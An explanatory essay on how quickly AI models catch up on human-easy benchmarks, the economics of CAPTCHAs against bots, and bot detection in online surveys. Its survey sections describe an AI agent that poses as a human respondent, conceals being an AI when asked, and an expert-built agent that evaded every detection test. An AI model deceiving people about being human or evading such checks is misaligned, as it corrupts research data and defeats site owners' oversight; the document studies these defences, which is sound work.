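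Of the options, moving away from text comes closest to testing what people find easy. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labeled the parts of an IKEA product, then gave models the instruction manual and asked which step first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Judging by a few informal trials, people could do the task in well under half an hour.

Tests could also run much longer, for example over a series of card games in which a player should improve with practice. They could rely on human judges, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as everyone else's. Or they could use mathematical problems that experts haven't solved but whose answers a program can check.

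Epoch AI expects trick questions like the car-wash one to matter less. It says they are getting harder to find, and that a model would probably catch such mistakes during a larger task. The questions may be getting harder to find, but Wu and colleagues still found plenty in mid-2026.

Some people doubt that new tests are worth building at all. Tests of expert ability can become easy for models very quickly. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. MirrorCode tests whether models can rebuild software without seeing its source code, and models had mastered many of its early tasks before its release.

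Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, replied to the pessimists in a podcast interview. He argued that if somebody wants a task done and can't get an AI system to do it after half a day of trying, that task could become a benchmark. Finding such tasks costs more than it used to, but knowing what AI can do is also worth more. GPQA took a lot of work, with experts from different fields trying one another's questions, and it lasted about two years even though reasoning models arrived in the meantime. Burnham also recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before spending months on a full test.

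Measuring the human baseline alone can take thousands of hours. If two skilled people each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, they will work 3,200 hours in total.

Results from autumn 2026 support Burnham's main point. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test covering fields such as chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. The leading models also had plenty of room to improve on the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's new index.

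Some of that room comes from dropping easy questions. For CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the other 40. If it also solved the 30 dropped problems, it would score 84% on the full set.

These tests are hard for most people too, so they are only weak evidence that testers can keep finding tasks that people find easy. Tests with pictures, such as the IKEA exercise and ActiveVision, are better evidence.

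### Twelve tests compared

The time between a test's launch and the first machine score above the human baseline seems to be shrinking. It was about five years for ARC-AGI-1, about two years for SimpleBench and six months for ARC-AGI-3. But this comparison includes only tests that machines have already passed, which biases it toward short times for recent tests. A test from 2026 can be included only if machines passed it within months, while one they haven't passed, such as ActiveVision, could still last for years.

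The gaps below are in percentage points, and a negative gap means machines were ahead. The table omits household chores and KataGo's weakness against rings because nobody has scored people and machines on them in the same way.

| Test | Launch | Gap at launch | Human baseline reached | Latest best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 (first published) | 28 (in 2018) | 2019, by the lower of two human figures | 90.1% (2019) |
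| WinoGrande | 2019 | 15 | Within 3 points by 2021 | 91.3% (2021) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 44 (in 2020) | December 2024 | 97.5%, saturated (July 2026) |
| BlindTest | 2024 | 22, assuming people score 100% | Within 3 points by early 2026 | 97.0%, nearly saturated (early 2026) |
| SimpleBench | 2024 | 42 | About September 2026 | 86.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 63 | Between December 2025 and June 2026 | 95.8% (November 2026) |
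| ClockBench | September 2025 | 76 | Not by April 2026 | 50.6% (April 2026) |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | About 20, against six-year-olds | By July 2026, using code | 90.5%, using code (July 2026) |
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | Early 2026 | 93 | No result for newer models | 5.9% (early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | About 48, against the estimated average tester | September 2026 | 79% to 81% on the standard harness, 100% with OpenAI's settings (November and December 2026) |
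| ActiveVision | July 2026 | 86 | Not by July 2026 | 10.6%, or 50.6% using code (July 2026) |
| Humanity's First Exam | November 2026 | −7 | Before launch | 97.8% on single attempts, 92.4% on families (November 2026) |

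## How long a test of being human should be expected to last

A test that guards a website usually fails long before machines do as well as people on it, because the site's owner cares about how many of the visitors the test lets in are bots.

### Why a test fails before machines match people

Suppose that bots are a share *b* of a site's visitors, that they pass the test with probability *q*, and that people pass it with probability *h*. Bots that pass are then a share *bq* of all visitors, and people who pass are a share (1 − *b*)*h*. Among those the site admits, the share of bots is

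*bq* / (*bq* + (1 − *b*)*h*)

Suppose 30% of visitors are bots, people pass 95% of the time, and the owner can tolerate 10% bots among new accounts. Setting the formula equal to 10% and solving for the bots' pass rate, *q*, gives 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.3) = 24.6%. So bots exceed the owner's limit once they pass more than about a quarter of the time, when people are still almost four times as likely to pass.

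Most sites also let visitors try again. With three tries, nearly every person gets in, and the site can tolerate bots getting in 25.9% of the time. A bot reaches that rate if it passes just 9.5% of single tries, since 1 − 0.905³ = 25.9%. Retries help bots far more than people, who rarely need them, so a fair evaluation should count successes on retries. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) did this when it ran AI agents through an online survey behind Cloudflare's bot check. An agent that got in after refreshing the page did not count as blocked.

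The threshold depends heavily on how many of the visitors are bots. These are the pass rates per try at which bots reach 10% of those admitted:

| Bots among visitors | One try | Three tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | 24.6% | 9.5% |
| 56% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

In the first row, the test lasts until bots pass as often as people, but that site could already tolerate its bots and didn't need a test. On any site that does need one, the test will stop keeping out enough bots before they reach that pass rate.

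The 56% figure is bots' share of all internet traffic, not of traffic to sign-up pages. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave it in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). Bot traffic includes search engines' crawlers, which most sites welcome. However, detection systems count only bots that identify themselves or match a known signature, so they miss agents that browse like people (Fortune, 2026).

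Attackers also partly control the share of bots. A bot that fails can come back as a new visitor, so an attacker whose bots rarely pass can send more of them. Even GPT-5.2's 5.9% pass rate on the Next-Gen CAPTCHAs would have exceeded the threshold on a site where 56% of visitors were bots and each had three tries, although the cost would have deterred nearly any attacker.

### What a pass costs

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the idea behind CAPTCHAs as an economic one, in which the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software. If one try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, an attacker needs 1/*q* tries on average, so the expected cost of a pass is *c*/*q*. That cost falls when models get better at the puzzle, and also when they only get cheaper to run.

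Attackers can also pay people to solve the puzzles, so they never need to pay more per solution than human solving services charge. For the Next-Gen puzzles, hired people were probably the cheaper option. Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1.25 cents per try and 46 cents per success, while people needed 31 seconds, which costs 13 cents at $15 an hour. A commenter on Schneier's post *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* asked how a model's running costs compare with paying someone a dollar a day. In ten hours, that person could solve over a thousand of these puzzles, for less than a tenth of a cent each. The model was more expensive at both wages, though neither is an actual quote from a solving service. To match the 13 cents at the same cost per try, the model would have had to pass nearly 10% of the time.

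A puzzle that people find easy can't keep out an attacker who is willing to hire people to solve it. It can only make getting in cost money. That can still protect an account for years if the cheapest way to pass the puzzle costs more than the account is worth to an attacker.

The most efficient solver is often not a leading AI model. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a script that two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote for a puzzle in which the visitor rotates part of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. The script used decades-old image-matching methods and solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds per puzzle and solved seven, or 96 seconds per correct answer, and GPT-4o solved one. A site owner who tested the puzzle only on chatbots would have thought it much safer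 than it was.

GPT-4o then scored ten out of ten when it could call the script, while Gemini did worse than the script because it sometimes overruled a correct answer. A tool can therefore suddenly take a model from almost no passes to a perfect score, even though the model hasn't changed and the test's owner had no trend to notice.

Attackers also adapt. In a 2026 study, whose abstract Schneier reprints in the same post, a CAPTCHA operator made changes every month for a simulated year, and a solver that kept learning recovered from all of them.

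The value of changing the test depends on how long a solver takes to recover. Suppose a solver normally passes 80% of the time and drops to zero after each monthly change. For its average to stay below 24.6%, recovery must take at least 21 of the 30 days. Even then, the average overstates the site's protection, because an attacker can wait for the solver to recover and open all the accounts in the last week.

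### Three ways to estimate the time left

The simplest assumption is that a test is equally likely to fail every year, however old it is. If that chance is 30%, a ten-year-old test and a new one both have a 70% chance of surviving the next year.

One view is that tests that have lasted will go on lasting, which is sometimes called the Lindy effect. On this view, each year a test survives is evidence that it is unusually hard. In a common version, a test that has survived for five years has an even chance of surviving five more.

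One can also use a test's difficulty and the trend in AI ability to compute when the test will fail. By this method, a test's age matters only because AI ability has grown since the test was made, and two tests of equal difficulty will fail at the same time even if one is ten years older.

The benchmark record is hard to reconcile with a constant yearly risk that machines will match people on a test. Before 2024, the twelve tests compared earlier had a combined total of about 14 years in which scores were known and people were still ahead. Machines reached the human baseline once in that time, on Winograd schemas. From 2024 on, the combined total is about seven years, and machines reached the baseline five times, roughly ten times the earlier rate. If the risk were constant, the chance of at least five of the six falling in the later period would be only about 2%. The twelve tests aren't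 a random sample, so the 2% shouldn't be taken too literally, but a risk estimated from the older tests would have been far too low for the recent ones.

Akhtar and colleagues' count of saturated benchmarks seems to give the Lindy rule some support. They found that 42.9% of tests under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. If the younger tests were a year old on average, a fixed yearly risk would imply that about 94% of tests had saturated by the age of five (1 − 0.571⁵), far more than the count shows. But, as noted earlier, the count probably misses many old tests that failed. The computed-date view also predicts a small effect of age, because the same current models take both old and new tests.

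Individual cases go against the Lindy rule. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five years when o3 reached the level of an ordinary person on it in December 2024, and no one could have predicted this from the test's age.

A CAPTCHA's age is especially misleading because it measures how long websites kept using the test, not how long the test kept bots out. Researchers' software solved 30% of Gimpy's puzzles and about 70% of Google's image puzzles, in each case two years after the test appeared. Both figures are above the 24.6% threshold, even with a single try. Websites went on using distorted text for many more years, presumably because most attackers didn't have the researchers' software or didn't think the accounts were worth the trouble.

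The computed date does best, although it is still imprecise. Suppose a puzzle follows the logistic curve that links test scores to general ability, with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and the recent pace of 14 index points a year. The log-odds of the machine score then rise by 2.94 a year. Starting from a pass rate of 1%:

| Event | Pass rate per try | Share of the way to parity | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
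| Site with 30% bots and three tries is lost | 9.5% | 31% | 10 months |
| Site with 30% bots and one try is lost | 24.6% | 46% | 14 months |
| Bots pass as often as people | 95% | 100% | 31 months |

The test stops protecting the site that allows three tries when AI is less than a third of the way to parity, measured in log-odds. If AI is now advancing twice as fast, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it might be, the ten months would fall to five. A shallower slope like WeirdML's would extend the ten months to about two years, though the slope for puzzles generated by a program is probably steep.

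An error like the five months by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat its forecast would be half of the ten months in the table.

A designer also can't easily tell where a puzzle starts on the curve. A solver with a true pass rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing 100 puzzles in a row, so seeing no passes in 100 attempts doesn't rule out a 1% rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the puzzle has about 19 months left, instead of 10 at a rate of 1%. For CAPTCHAs in particular, the ability index is a weak guide to skill at seeing and clicking, and a purpose-built script can solve a puzzle without any progress in general ability. The computed date is therefore closer to a latest date than to a best guess.

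### Attention checks in online surveys

Researchers who run online surveys use tests of their own. An *attention check* is a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree". Researchers designed it to catch careless people, but it also caught simple bots.

Some of these checks are much older than the models they are now used to screen out. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data*, guidance from August 2025, describes questions that filter out bots and hasty respondents. Its example says that a man couldn't lift his son "because he was so weak" and asks which of them was weak. This is a Winograd schema, a type of question on which language models had scored 90% six years earlier.

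For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an agent that takes surveys while posing as a person. A program reads each page and sends the questions to OpenAI's o4-mini, along with the agent's earlier answers and an invented age, income, education and home state. The agent took 20 kinds of attention check 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials.

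The agent also hid that it was an AI. Some surveys include a *reverse shibboleth*, a task that is easy for a language model and nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of these. It never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in a town that doesn't exist. Westwood generated the answers without the slower software that fills in the web pages, so the results don't show whether the agent's typing and clicking would have passed as human.

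At that pass rate, an attention check can do more harm than good. Suppose 5% of those who start a survey are agents and people pass the check 90% of the time. Agents then make up 5.5% of those who remain, by the admission formula. Whenever *q* is higher than *h*, the test removes a larger share of the people than of the agents.

A small number of bots can also change a survey's result. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents, at most 3.3% of a sample, could have changed which candidate was ahead.

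Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and two follow-up articles overstate the danger and mix up different risks. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question. But it is reasonable to distinguish, as they do, whether an agent can pass as a person from how many agents are taking surveys.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to respondents on seven online platforms. The people tested in person make the study especially useful, because more than 16% of them failed some of the tests. Without that baseline, a researcher might have taken those failures as signs of bots.

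Five tests worked well. The best one flagged answers that were typed unusually fast or at an unusually steady pace, or that showed suspicious pasting. The others were a reverse shibboleth, two instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read, and reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background score. Commercial agents given simple instructions always failed at least one of the five tests, while only 2.4% of the people did.

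The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on a platform that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If all agents and 2.4% of people fail, a failure rate of 6.0% implies that about 3.7% of respondents are agents, since (0.060 − 0.024)/(1 − 0.024) = 0.037. A failure rate of 41.0% implies that about 40% are. These may be overestimates, because people at home can paste text or look things up, which Zhang and colleagues' supervised group could not easily do. Undetected agents would make the true figures higher.

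The five tests look for differences between people and machines, including things that machines do too well. None relies on people being better at something, so better models won't automatically defeat them, but somebody who knows about the tests can. One expert, who knew all the tests and could practice on the survey, built an agent that was never caught, though the expert didn't try to evade reCAPTCHA. Six agents built by experts without that knowledge were caught every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to vary their tests, which means relying on secrecy, an approach that von Ahn and colleagues had ruled out for CAPTCHAs in 2003.

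The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Westwood had estimated a cost of about 5 cents for a survey paying $1.50. At $6.23 nobody would run the agent for the money, so the tests are a good defense against ordinary fraud but a poor one against someone who wants to change a result. Running 52 such agents would cost about $324, although the attacker would also need 52 accounts that the pollster happened to sample.

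Other studies from 2026 also found that behavior identifies agents more reliably than the content of their answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioral clues added an average of 14 percentage points to the probability of ranking an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign, and that many agents admitted to being AI when asked. Whether asking works depends on the agent's instructions. Westwood's agent never admitted to being AI when asked to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if not.

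Westwood expects that researchers will keep inventing questions that trick particular models, but that these are "likely to be fleeting".

### What replaces the puzzles

Websites are moving in the same direction as surveys, away from asking what a visitor can do.

A *behavioral score* checks whether a visit looks like a person's. Its accuracy is hard to judge because most published comparisons come from companies that sell such systems. In *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, for example, Roundtable compared its own product, Proof of Human, with four rivals, including reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile. These results, and those of any later comparison Roundtable makes of Proof of Human, are a vendor's own findings until someone independent reproduces them.

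Resemble AI, another vendor, reported that six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised AI agents, while its own caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026) notes in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company gave neither a sample size nor a figure for how often its tool wrongly blocked people. Without that error rate, the 98.8% means little, since a tool that blocked everybody would catch 100% of agents. If the figures for the rival tools are right, those tools barely help. On a site where 30% of visitors are disguised agents, a tool that catches 14.8% of them and admits 95% of people would let in a group that is still 28% agents.

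Because these scores depend on data about each visitor, people who protect their privacy get worse treatment. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, says visitors who use a private window or a VPN run into registration walls, blocked pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. Some sites can't use the scores. The rotation puzzles that the Bern researchers solved came from sites whose visitors turn off JavaScript to avoid tracking, and without JavaScript a site can't record how the mouse moves.

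*Device attestation* verifies that a visitor is using approved software on trusted hardware. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the device, and the device uses it to prove what it is running. Google proposed a version for the web called Web Environment Integrity and abandoned it in 2023. Apple has used another, Private Access Tokens, since 2022. An Apple device gets a limited batch of single-use tokens and sends them to websites, which can't use them to link one visit to the next.

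Apple's system reveals little about the visitor as long as the two parties that run it don't share what they know. The larger drawback is that device makers decide which software is acceptable, which puts people with other devices at a disadvantage and could lock out a new browser. Attestation also doesn't show that a person is present. A bot running on an approved phone passes, and the attacker's main expense is buying phones.

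A *personhood credential* would come closer to the original aim. An issuer checks that someone is a real person, ideally giving each person only one credential, and the holder can then prove this to websites without giving a name. The check is the difficult part, because the issuer has to examine a document, a face or another physical feature, or meet the person, and anyone who has no papers or is unwilling to hand over such data cannot get a credential. The credential also proves only that a person obtained it. Westwood raises this objection to identity checks for surveys, since a verified person could start the survey and leave an agent to finish it. People could also sell or lend their credentials.

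In June 2026 Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced work on a system that mostly avoids the question of who is human. Mozilla argues that bots do harm because they act in such large numbers, so a site only needs to know that each visitor is staying within a limit. Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, would work in three steps:

1. A service that already knows the user, such as a VPN company with paying subscribers, gives the user's browser a few anonymous endorsements.
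2. When the user visits a new site, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential. The site learns that one of the services it trusts vouched for the user, but not which one.
3. The credential contains a hidden counter. The site can raise or lower it depending on how the visitor behaves, and learns only whether the visitor is still within the limit.

The four approaches compare as follows:

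| Method | What it verifies | Cost to privacy | Who may lose access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioral score | The visit looks human | The site tracks behavior and device details | People who block tracking |
| Device attestation | Approved software on trusted hardware | Low if the operators don't share data | People with other devices or new browsers |
| Personhood credential | An issuer has checked that the holder is a person | The issuer handles identity or body data | People the issuer can't or won't check |
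| PACT | The visitor has something scarce and is within a limit | Very low, if the design works | People with no service to vouch for them |

When each endorsement allows only a limited number of visits, an attacker's price no longer depends on solving puzzles. If an endorsement costs *k* to obtain and allows *n* visits, each visit costs *k*/*n*, whereas a puzzle pass costs *c*/*q*. A subscription costs the same however good AI gets. But Mozilla also counts accounts on free services as scarce, because keeping one up takes some work. AI agents can increasingly do that work, and if they open accounts in bulk, *k* will fall just as the price of a CAPTCHA did. A site also can't see which service vouched for a visitor, so it has to give everyone the same initial access, which in practice means the level it would give visitors from the least reliable service it accepts.

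Under PACT, people without a suitable endorsement would still have to create an account or solve a CAPTCHA, so the puzzles would remain as a fallback for those with the fewest online accounts. PACT would also let an AI agent use its owner's credentials, or let the company that runs the agent vouch for it, so a valid token would not mean that the visitor was human. PACT was not yet running at the end of July 2026, according to Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*.
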